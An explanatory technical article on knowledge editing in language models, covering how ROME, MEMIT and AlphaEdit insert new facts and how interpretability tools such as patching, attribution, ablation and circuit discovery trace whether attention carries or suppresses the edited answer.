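# How attention restores or suppresses edited facts in language models

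## How a model recalls a fact and what an edit changes

Knowledge editing methods change one fact in a trained language model by altering a small part of its weights. They exist mainly because retraining a large model to correct a single fact costs far too much. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) edit GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to complete "Eiffel Tower is located in" with New York. Paris is the old answer, or *o*, and New York is the new answer, or *o\**.

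The weights that such an edit changes act early in the network, on one token of the subject's name. The model produces its answer at the end of the network, after the last word of the prompt. Attention, which moves information between words, has to carry the result of the edit from the subject's name to that last word.

### From prompt to answer

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the name "Pietro Mennea" makes four), and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 48 in the older GPT-2 XL. At layer ℓ the vector at position *i* changes by addition:

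$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here *a* is the output of the layer's attention heads and *m* the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP. The running sum *x* is the residual stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares it to a bank of sliders, one for each property, which heads and MLPs push up or down as the token moves through the layers. Since layers only add to the stream, a layer can't delete what an earlier one wrote and can only cancel it by adding an opposing vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, the last token of the prompt, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

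The MLP works on each position separately. Normalisation aside, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix *W*. Much of the editing literature treats this as a lookup, in which the intermediate vector is a key, *k*, and the second matrix returns a value, *Wk*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a single weight. If one unit of the key is active for the Golden Gate Bridge, a large weight from that unit to an "in San Francisco" feature is enough to recall the fact. This example is idealised, but it is close to the model of recall that the editing methods are based on.

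Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes attention weights, the proportions in which it combines the vectors at the available tokens. It then transforms the combined vector with its own matrices and adds the result at the current position. Different matrices determine which tokens a head draws from and what it adds. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the vector at "Tower" forms without any information from "is located in", so whatever the model retrieves there has to work for any question about the tower.

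### The three steps of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave the account of this process that most later work on editing builds on. It has three steps:

1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token ("Tower") with many attributes of the subject.
2. Information about the relation moves from its own tokens to the final position.
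3. Attention heads in later layers, reading from the final position, extract the one attribute that fits the relation.

The evidence comes from GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly, and blocked attention from the final position to chosen tokens by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. They blocked a band of neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer might already have reached the final position at an earlier one. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest drop at lower layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before information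 about the subject.

Geva and colleagues studied the enrichment step with the logit lens, a technique that here treats the vector at the last subject token as if it were the model's final vector. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, words such as Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark rank highly for "Iron Man". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-ranked words also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token vectors before any layer has acted. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero removed about 88% of these subject-related words, while zeroing the attention layers instead removed less than 30%.

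Extraction is the most important step here. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer wrote a vector to the final position whose top word was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. At the moment of extraction, the right answer ranked around thousandth, on average, in the subject's vector, so the attention heads were not simply copying the subject's strongest word. The heads also seem to store facts. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights already mapped the subject's tokens to the answer. An edit confined to MLPs does not change those mappings.

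The account has gaps even for the models it describes. Nearly a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention, and the logit lens is only an approximation, especially poor in early layers. The general outline still holds in newer models, but the details are less clear-cut. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the same two active sites in every language model it tests: early layers at the subject tokens, and middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models early attention contributes more than the MLP at the last subject token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), summing up recent work, describes recall as several mechanisms whose effects add together.

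Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, study the enrichment step in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They look for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. To test whether a layer is needed, they feed it vectors from a prompt about a different subject (e.g. Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel) and check whether the model still gives the same answer. Most facts require more than one layer, and the required layers are not adjacent. Most facts also have at least one alternative set of layers, larger and deeper in the network, that works when the usual set is unavailable. These alternative sets appear under intervention but not in ordinary runs, so the results do not prove that an edited model uses them.

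### How ROME writes a new fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the reference method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then restores single internal vectors to see which bring the answer back. This led them to single out the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. ROME changes the second matrix *W* of one such MLP, at layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and, by default, layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J.

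ROME first finds the key for the subject. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", records the intermediate MLP vector at the last subject token, and averages the results into *k\**. It averages because the vector changes with the text before the name. The preceding texts are random strings of about ten tokens or fewer, so they give some protection against a change of context, but little against a prompt that opens with a paragraph about Paris. Without these random strings, ROME's overall score on its authors' benchmark falls from 89.2 to 86.1.

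Next comes the value, *v\**. No weights change yet. The procedure replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a free vector *z* and adjusts *z* by gradient descent:

$$v^* = \arg\min_z \; -\log P_{z}(o^* \mid p) \; + \; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

The first term raises the probability of New York after the edit prompt *p*, again averaged over the random prefixes. The second keeps the model's continuations of *p'*, "Eiffel Tower is a", close to what they were before the edit, so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The objective rewards any vector that makes the later layers output New York. It does not require *v\** to resemble the vector of a landmark that the model learned during training to place in New York.

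Finally ROME inserts the pair into the matrix. It looks for a new matrix *Ŵ* that fits the existing keys *K* and values *V* as well as possible in the least-squares sense, under the condition that *Ŵk\** equals *v\** exactly. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

Meng and colleagues estimate *C*, up to a scale that cancels out of the formula, from 100,000 keys collected while the model reads Wikipedia. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank-one" means. For any other key *k*, the output moves in the direction *v\** − *Wk\**, by a fraction

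$$\frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

of the full change. A key with no overlap with *k\**, measured this way, keeps its old value.

A toy case with two dimensions shows the effect. Let the two entries of each value stand for Paris and New York, and take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k^* = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Wk^* = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

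Before the edit, the Eiffel Tower key returns 3 for Paris and 1 for New York. The edit is to reverse this. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simpler form of the update without *C*. It adds (−2, 2) times (2, 1), divided by 5:

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & -0.4 \\ 0.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.8 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

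The tower's key now returns (1, 3), as intended. But suppose the Louvre has the key (1, 1). It overlaps with *k\** and takes 60% of the change, from (2, 1) to (0.8, 2.2), so the Louvre has moved to New York as well. Now bring *C* back in, and suppose that out of five sampled keys four were (1, 1) and one was (1, 0). Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 2.2 \\ 1.6 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

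| Key | Before the edit | After, without *C* | After, with *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Louvre, common (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.8, 2.2) | (1.6, 1.4) |
| Rare key (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) | (−0.6, 1.6) |

The model again places the Louvre in Paris, but only by a narrow margin. In exchange, the rare key now takes 80% of the change, up from 40%. *C* shifts the disturbance from directions that are common in ordinary text to uncommon ones. Two dimensions leave little room for this, but real keys have thousands, so collisions are milder.

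None of this shows that the model stores the fact in the layer ROME edits. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers where edits work best often differ from the layers that tracing identifies. Hochman and colleagues suggest a reason. If the subject's vector must pass through several necessary stages, an edit at any one of them can succeed, wherever the fact is stored.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

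ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with MEMIT, which spreads each change over several MLP layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. MEMIT first optimises a target vector *z* for the residual stream at the last subject token after the top layer of that range, *L*. It then goes through the layers from the bottom up and has each layer ℓ supply a share of the remaining gap between *z* and the current vector *h*:

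$$r^{\ell} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - \ell + 1}$$

MEMIT thus edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap, layer 4 to close a fifth of what is left, and so on up to layer 8, which it edits to close all of the rest. After each step it recomputes the activations, because changing one layer alters the keys of the layers above. Spreading the change across layers helps when there are many edits. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the new answer was the model's top prediction in 96.7% of cases with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME.

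*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection that removes from the weight update every component that would act on the keys of a large sample of preserved facts, so the edited matrix returns practically the same values for those keys as before. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the method's main scores and found that they hold up to 3,000 successive edits and decline after about 5,000. The projection protects the sampled keys in that matrix, but it does not limit how later layers respond to the new vector at the edited subject.

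### CounterFact and the standard measures

Most of the experiments on edited models use CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. It has 21,919 records. Each asks for one false fact that the unedited model usually considers less likely than the truth, for example that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow and not in Ankara. A record also holds two paraphrases of the edit prompt, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the old answer (for the university, the Turkish Red Crescent; for the Eiffel Tower, places like the Louvre), and some openings for free text. Editors then report three scores:

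- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the edit prompt.
- Generalisation is the same share on the paraphrases, such as "The Tower of Eiffel stands in".
- Locality, which many papers call specificity, is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the old answer, still correct there, keeps the higher probability.

In GPT-J, ROME reaches 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% generalisation, and locality falls only from 83.0% to 78.9%. The test is lenient, though, because each score compares only two probabilities, so an edit can pass even when the model's top prediction is a third word. The prompts are also short and plain, which matters more for what follows. The neighbouring prompts do not mention the edited subject, and no text about the old answer comes before the edit prompt.

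### What the edit leaves to attention

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all put the new fact into MLPs at the last subject token. The edit adds nothing directly at the final position, where the answer forms, because the keys there are not much like *k\**. Meng and colleagues base MEMIT on this separation, in which MLPs add to the memory at the subject and attention at the last token reads it later.

Attention itself can be edited. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the matrices of all heads in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where tracing had shown attention to matter most. The model then repeated the new fact on the original prompt but failed on paraphrases, while ROME's MLP edit worked on both. Writing early at the subject lets an edit work on paraphrases, but the edit then depends on attention heads that it doesn't change.

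ROME optimises *v\** with the rest of the network running, which ensures that those heads deliver New York for the edit prompt and its random prefixes. On other prompts, the heads may read too much or too little from the edited token, and a question that reaches the tower only through an intermediate step may not use the edited vector at all. The unedited layers also still write to the same residual stream. MLPs above the edit process the subject with their old weights, and some heads may still map "Eiffel Tower" to Paris. The score of New York at the final position is therefore the sum of contributions from the edit and from the rest of the model, which learned that the tower is in Paris.

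## Tools for following an edited fact through attention

Many attention heads add to the score of New York at the final position, and some add to the score of Paris. To explain why an edit holds or fails, researchers need to know how much each head adds and whether the answer would change without it. They estimate the amount from the vectors of an ordinary run. They test whether the answer would change by replacing or removing a vector during the run. The two results often disagree, partly because of how the methods work and partly because of how models respond when their vectors are changed.

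### What one head contributes

At the final position *T*, a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens of the prompt. Leaving normalisation aside, Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\sum_{p=1}^{T} \alpha_p \, W^O W^V x_p, \qquad \alpha_p = \mathrm{softmax}_p\big(W^Q x_T \cdot W^K x_p\big)$$

Here *x*ₚ is the residual-stream vector at token *p* as it enters the layer, and αₚ is the attention weight on that token. The matrices *W^Q* and *W^K* determine the weights, while *W^V* and *W^O* turn each vector into what the head writes. A dot product with *u*, the row of the model's output matrix that belongs to New York, converts the sum into a contribution to New York's score:

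$$c(o^*) = \sum_{p=1}^{T} \alpha_p v_p, \qquad v_p = u_{o^*} \cdot W^O W^V x_p$$

The value contribution of token *p*, written *v*ₚ, is the amount the head would add to New York's score if it attended only to that token.

A ROME edit leaves these four matrices unchanged, but it changes the vector at "Tower" in the layers above the edited MLP. That can change how much weight the head puts on "Tower" (through *W^K*), what the head writes from it (through *W^V* and *W^O*), or both. The edit can also change the other terms of the sum, because earlier heads may already have carried some of it to "is located in", which comes after "Tower". Since a head's weights add up to one, any extra weight on "Tower" reduces the weight on other tokens.

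An invented example shows how the two changes combine. Suppose the edit raises a head's weight on "Tower" from 0.30 to 0.36, and the value contribution of "Tower" to New York from 0.2 to 2.0. The contribution then rises from 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 to 0.36 × 2.0 = 0.72. With a prime for the edited model, the rise of 0.66 splits as follows:

$$\alpha' v' - \alpha v = \underbrace{(\alpha' - \alpha)\,v}_{0.012} + \underbrace{\alpha\,(v' - v)}_{0.54} + \underbrace{(\alpha' - \alpha)(v' - v)}_{0.108}$$

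The change in weight alone adds 0.012 to the head's contribution to New York, the change in value alone adds 0.54, and the two changes together add the remaining 0.108. Attention maps from before and after the edit would show the weight rising by a fifth, but not that the contribution grew twelvefold. If the weight had stayed at 0.30, the contribution would still have reached 0.60, and this head's attention map would look the same as before.

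### Reading contributions from an ordinary run

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to one internal vector, giving a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector can be the residual stream itself or the output of a single component. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies edited models that revert to the old answer. It applies the lens at the final position to the vectors that enter and leave each MLP and each attention output matrix. If the old answer is much more probable in the vector leaving an attention layer than in the one entering it, that layer may have brought the answer back.

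The lens does poorly in early layers because it skips the later layers that would normally process the vector. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Replacing the output of an early layer had a large effect on the answer's score, even though the lens showed almost nothing about the answer in that output. Later layers must therefore convert the early layers' output into a form that the output matrix can use. Just above the edited MLP, the vector at "Tower" may carry the whole edit even if the lens does not rank New York near the top.

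Direct attribution measures how much the output of each head and MLP at the final position contributes to a given answer's score. The final vector is a sum of component outputs and the output matrix is linear, so if the scale of the final normalisation is fixed at its value from the run, the score splits exactly into one share per component, plus a constant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this share the component's direct effect.

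Only components that write to the final position can have a direct effect on the prediction, because output at other positions reaches it only through attention heads. The edited MLP writes at "Tower", so direct attribution assigns it exactly zero. The method instead attributes the MLP's effect to the heads that carry its output to the final position and to any later layers that build on that output. It also assigns little or nothing to an early head that only helps later heads attend to "Tower".

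The shares also need careful interpretation because scores are not probabilities. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words whose scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first word a probability of 3%. A component that adds 3 to the first word's score and 1 to each of the others raises the first word's probability to 20%. A component that adds 6 to the first word's score and 4 to each of the others has twice the direct effect on the first word but produces the same probabilities. Rushing and Nanda, like McGrath and colleagues, therefore subtract the average score over the vocabulary. Comparing New York's score with Paris's also solves the problem.

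Yu and Ananiadou's own measure, neuron-level knowledge attribution, works with log-probabilities instead. Let *x* be the residual stream just before a component adds its vector *a*. The component's importance for a word *w* is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(a) = \log p(w \mid x + a) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

with both probabilities read through the logit lens. The measure applies equally to a layer, a head or a single neuron, meaning one column of an output matrix multiplied by its activation. To test it, Yu and Ananiadou set the ten highest-ranked MLP neurons for each sentence to zero. In Llama-7B, a model from 2023, the average probability of the right answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. When they chose the neurons by a score close to direct attribution, it fell to 10.8%, so the advantage is real but small. The logarithm matters more for where one finds the neurons. A plain increase in probability picks out only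 the deepest layers, from 23 upwards, because the probability hardly moves before then, whereas the logarithmic version finds neurons from layer 17.

Components that act indirectly need a separate search. Yu and Ananiadou look for "query neurons", which contribute little to the answer themselves but activate the neurons that do. They rank candidates by how well each one's output vector matches the input weights of the neurons it would activate. Setting 1,000 query neurons in the shallow MLPs to zero cut the answer's probability by about 95% in both GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, compared with about 1% for random neurons. A ranking by importance for the answer would have missed most of these query neurons.

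For edited models, the useful quantity is the difference between two such measurements. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compute the importance *C* of each attention layer and each MLP layer for an answer *y*, once in the edited model and once in the unedited one:

$$\Delta C_{\ell}(y) = C_{\ell}^{\mathrm{edit}}(y) - C_{\ell}^{\mathrm{base}}(y)$$

A positive value for New York means that the layer supports New York more than it did before the edit. Cao and colleagues average these differences over successful edits of facts that the unedited model knew, and compare them with the differences for failed edits. They use GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, both older models, and describe the underlying method as observational.

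The difference Δ*C* can change even when a head does not, because a vector's importance depends on what the stream already contains. Suppose that only New York and Paris compete, and that a head adds 1 to New York's score. If the two cities were level before, the head's importance for New York is 0.38. If earlier layers of the edited model have already put New York 3 points ahead, the same vector has an importance of 0.03. Δ*C* would then show a loss of 0.35 for an unchanged head. A layer's total also does not separate changes in attention weights from changes in values.

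Attribution methods can't show that a component caused the answer, because that requires intervening in the run. For example, a head may add 0.72 to New York's score without changing the answer, either because New York leads by ten or because a later layer cancels the contribution.

### Copying vectors between runs

Activation patching takes a vector from a donor run, inserts it in the same place in a recipient run, and lets the recipient compute everything after that point as usual. The result is a change in the probability of one or more answers. Studies of editing use four versions:

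| Method | Donor run | Recipient run | Material copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Intact prompt | Same model, with noise on the subject | Vectors at one token, usually from several layers |
| Patching between prompts | Edited model, prompt with a misleading prefix | Edited model, plain prompt | Residual stream at one token and layer |
| Patching between models | Edited model | Unedited model, same prompt | Attention, MLP or whole-layer outputs at one token |
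| Patching attention weights | Unedited model | Edited model, same prompt | Attention weights only |

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* illustrates causal tracing with a prompt about the Space Needle. On the intact prompt, the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.923. The researcher then adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the probability drops to 0.001. In further runs, the researcher keeps the noise but replaces the vectors at one token, across ten neighbouring layers, with those from the intact run. The recovery in Seattle's probability is the tracing effect for that token and window of layers. Repeating this over all tokens and layers gives a map of where information about the answer is present.

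A large tracing effect means that the restored vectors carry enough information to recover the answer. It does not mean that the weights of those layers store the fact, or that the model needs them to produce the answer. Restoring a window of ten layers also makes the effect harder to locate.

Patching between prompts is useful for studying why an edit holds in one context and fails in another. Xie and colleagues run an edited model on a plain prompt, such as "The President of the United States is", and again with a prefix that brings up the old answer, such as a question about whether Joe Biden is the president. They then copy the residual stream from the prefixed run into the plain run, one layer at a time, at either the last subject token or the final position, and record the probabilities of the old and edited answers. Both runs use the same weights, so any difference between them comes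 from the prefix.

A residual-stream vector contains everything the layers below have written. Patching it at the final position after the last layer reproduces the donor's answer, so patching in late layers is guaranteed to have some effect. The layer at which the old answer overtakes the new one shows when the prefix takes effect, but not which head is responsible.

Patching between models uses the same prompt on the edited and unedited models. Wang and colleagues copy outputs from edited GPT-J into the unedited model, six layers at a time, and measure how far the probability of a correct answer falls. Their prompts state the edited fact and then ask about another landmark. Copying MLP outputs lowered that probability by up to 4.59 percentage points and copying attention outputs by up to 3.74, while the whole edit lowered it by 5.26. The two effects add up to more than the total, probably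 because a changed MLP output at "Tower" also changes what later attention heads read there. Patching results therefore cannot be added up as shares of the damage, as direct effects can.

Patching only the attention weights separates the effect of where the heads attend from the effect of the values at those positions. Wang and colleagues store the unedited model's attention weights and substitute them into the edited model over ten consecutive layers, using the same prompt. In the invented example, this would return the weight from 0.36 to 0.30 and leave the value at 2.0, so the contribution would fall from 0.72 to 0.60. The reverse experiment, which puts the edited weight in the unedited model, would raise the contribution only from 0.06 to 0.072. The same shift in attention changes the contribution by 0.12 in the edited model but by only 0.012 in the unedited one, because the larger figure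 includes the joint term of 0.108, which arises only when both the weight and the value change. If restoring the weights repairs an answer, the shift in attention was necessary for the error, but it may have mattered only because the edit had put such a large value at "Tower". If the answer stays wrong, the values may still be the cause.

All four methods create combinations of vectors that no ordinary run produces. Comparing the edited and unedited models on the same prompt limits this problem, because the two runs differ only in the effects of the edit. Adding noise to the prompt's subject, by contrast, produces an input unlike anything in the training data.

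### Removing heads, and what the other layers do

Head ablation measures how much an attention head affects the model's answer. The researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, its average output over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt, and records the change in the answer's score. This change is the head's total effect, including any effect through later layers.

Zeroing is the simplest option and the most disruptive. A head does not normally write a zero vector, so later layers receive a stream that they did not encounter in training. The final normalisation reacts as well. It divides the residual stream by a scale *S* that is proportional to the stream's length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. Every remaining contribution then counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the answer's score from this effect alone, for a head with nothing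 after it:

$$\Delta \text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

Here *S'* is the scale after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the answer's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S'* is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the scale offsets more than half of the loss. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where it contributed most. *S*/*S'* exceeded 1 on all of these tokens when they zeroed the head's output, on 99% when they replaced it with the average output, and on 91% when they replaced it with output from an unrelated text. Zeroing another head could raise the answer's score even though that head had been supporting the answer.

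Normalisation is one part of self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as the change in the answer's score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, most clearly for heads in later layers, and attribute perhaps 30% of it to normalisation. Self-repair is incomplete on average and varies widely between prompts. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicts how much removing the head changes the score.

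McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair in factual recall on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, then recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. When they removed an attention layer that supported the answer, a later attention layer often increased its own support. In one example, layer 20 compensated for the removal of layer 18. The late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less when attention contributed less. At the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout can't explain the self-repair.

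A calculation from the same paper shows why an ablation without effect is hard to interpret. Suppose a head writes *x*, which equals *u* in an ordinary run, and a later layer adds *f*. In the first circuit, *f* is always −*x*, so the later layer cancels whatever the head writes and the output is always 0. In the second, *f* is 0 when the head is active and *u* when it is ablated, so the output is *u* either way. In both circuits, ablation finds no effect and direct attribution gives the head a contribution of *u*, yet the head produces the output only in the second. Measuring the later layer's output before and after the ablation distinguishes the two circuits.

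Both studies of self-repair used unedited models, but an MLP edit leaves the later layers unchanged, so there is little reason to expect self-repair to disappear after an edit. If a researcher removes a head that writes Paris and the edited model still answers Paris, the head may have been irrelevant, or another head may have compensated for its removal. Removing several heads at once, or checking which heads grow stronger after the removal, helps distinguish these two explanations.

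Later layers also partly cancel the output of earlier ones in ordinary runs, when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer's output points partly against that of the layer before. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, −1 for opposite ones) averages about −0.2 between neighbouring layers and falls as low as −0.4. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and a layer corrects more when the one before it has written more. Direct attribution would record this as a gain for New York in one layer and a loss in the next, and neither number measures what remains after both layers. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, on which much of the tracing literature relies, so a map of contributions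 from GPT-2 XL may be easier to interpret than one from a newer model.

### Finding circuits automatically

Automatic circuit discovery treats the model as a graph, because testing heads one by one misses how they depend on each other. The nodes are the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, and an edge connects two nodes if the output of one is part of the input of the other. Removing an edge stops one component from receiving another's output, while all other components still receive it.

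Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, set each edge in the model's graph to zero in turn and compute how far the log-probability of the answer falls. If the fall is below a threshold, they delete the edge for good. They then run the remaining edges, called the circuit, on their own. They tested this on 14 kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 medium. On the cases used to build them, circuits with less than a tenth of the original graph kept the right answer among the top ten words 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the full model. On new cases, the circuits reached 47% and the full model 44%, while random circuits of the same size reached zero.

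Results varied widely around these averages. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, the circuit kept only 20% of the answers that the full model had ranked in its top ten. On new questions about which country a landmark is in, the circuit scored 36% and the full model 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components lowered the full model's score. If so, the circuit leaves out components that act against the answer, which are among those a researcher most wants to find in an edited model.

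Testing every edge separately is slow, since each test needs its own run. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates all the effects from a few runs. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, apply it to questions that take several steps. It needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one of the same form, for example a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and the same question about Lionel Messi's. The score of an edge *e* is

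$$\phi(e) \approx \big(x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}}\big)\cdot \frac{g_e(1) + g_e(2) + \dots + g_e(m)}{m}$$

The bracketed term is the difference between what the edge carries in the two runs. Each *g*ₑ is the gradient of the performance measure with respect to what the edge carries, and the fraction averages these gradients over *m* evenly spaced steps from the corrupted input to the clean one. Zhao and colleagues use five steps and keep the highest-scoring edges (4,000 in GPT-2 large).

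The averaging comes from integrated gradients. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applies the same idea to single neurons, raising each from zero to its actual value and adding up the gradients along the way. A single gradient can mislead when a component's effect has already levelled off. Suppose the measure equals *x* up to 1 and then stays at 1, and an edge moves *x* from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 1. The gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, so an estimate from the clean run alone would be 0. Five steps, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, give gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives 0.8, which is close to the true effect.

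EAP-IG gives only an estimate, which depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If only the person changes between the two prompts, edges that carry the relation ("head of state") hold nearly the same vector in both runs, so their scores are close to zero even if the answer depends on them. Ranking edges by the absolute size of their scores also mixes those that promote the answer with those that suppress it. The researcher chooses how many edges to keep, so the size of a circuit is not a finding about the model.

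### Why the edited model has to be traced

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that causal tracing in the unedited model was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the study measured the tracing effect at nine layers, edited the fact with ROME at each of those layers, and recorded how far the probability of the new answer rose towards its maximum. In most layers, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was near zero. At layer 6, ROME's default, it was −0.13, meaning that edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

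ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variance for tracing to explain. But the study also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and varied the task, for example by erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of it unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the strongest links to tracing appeared in an artificial task that copied the set-up of causal tracing, including its noise. The experiments cover only short English prompts and two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

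The result is consistent with causal tracing, which locates the vectors that carry a fact during a run. An edit at another layer can override what those vectors contain. Tracing had also identified the last subject token as important, and editing there does work better on average than at other tokens. Zhao and colleagues find a circuit for the original facts in the unedited model and restrict the weight changes to it. They report better answers to multi-step questions than with methods that edit a fixed set of layers. That is some evidence that localisation can help with editing, though their method also trains attention weights, and multi-step questions test something different from recall of a single fact.

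The case for tracing the edited model is stronger when following the new answer. A trace of unedited GPT-J shows how it arrives at Paris. ROME's new vector at "Tower" only has to make the later layers produce New York, so the heads that respond to it may not be the ones that carried Paris in the unedited model. Cao and colleagues cite the localisation result as their reason for measuring contributions to the old and new answers separately after the edit.

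## How attention carries the new answer when an edit works

The edited MLP writes at the last subject token, but the model answers from the final position. To find where information moves between the two, Xie and colleagues copied vectors between runs of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME and MEMIT edits. Vectors at the last subject token affected the answer mainly in the earlier layers, and vectors at the final position mainly in the later ones. Only attention can move information between positions, so some attention layers must carry the new answer, New York, to the final position. It is less clear how much the later MLPs contribute, and whether attention has to work differently after an edit.

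### One edited fact

In 2024, Yao and colleagues compared the circuits of small models before and after an edit. They used ROME to make "Intel" the answer for a subject whose name includes "controller". Before the edit, head 3 of layer 15 read from the "controller" token and wrote "controller" to the final position. After the edit, the same head wrote "Intel", which by that layer had become the top-ranked word in the residual stream. ROME doesn't change the head's matrices, so the vectors the head reads or its attention weights must have changed.

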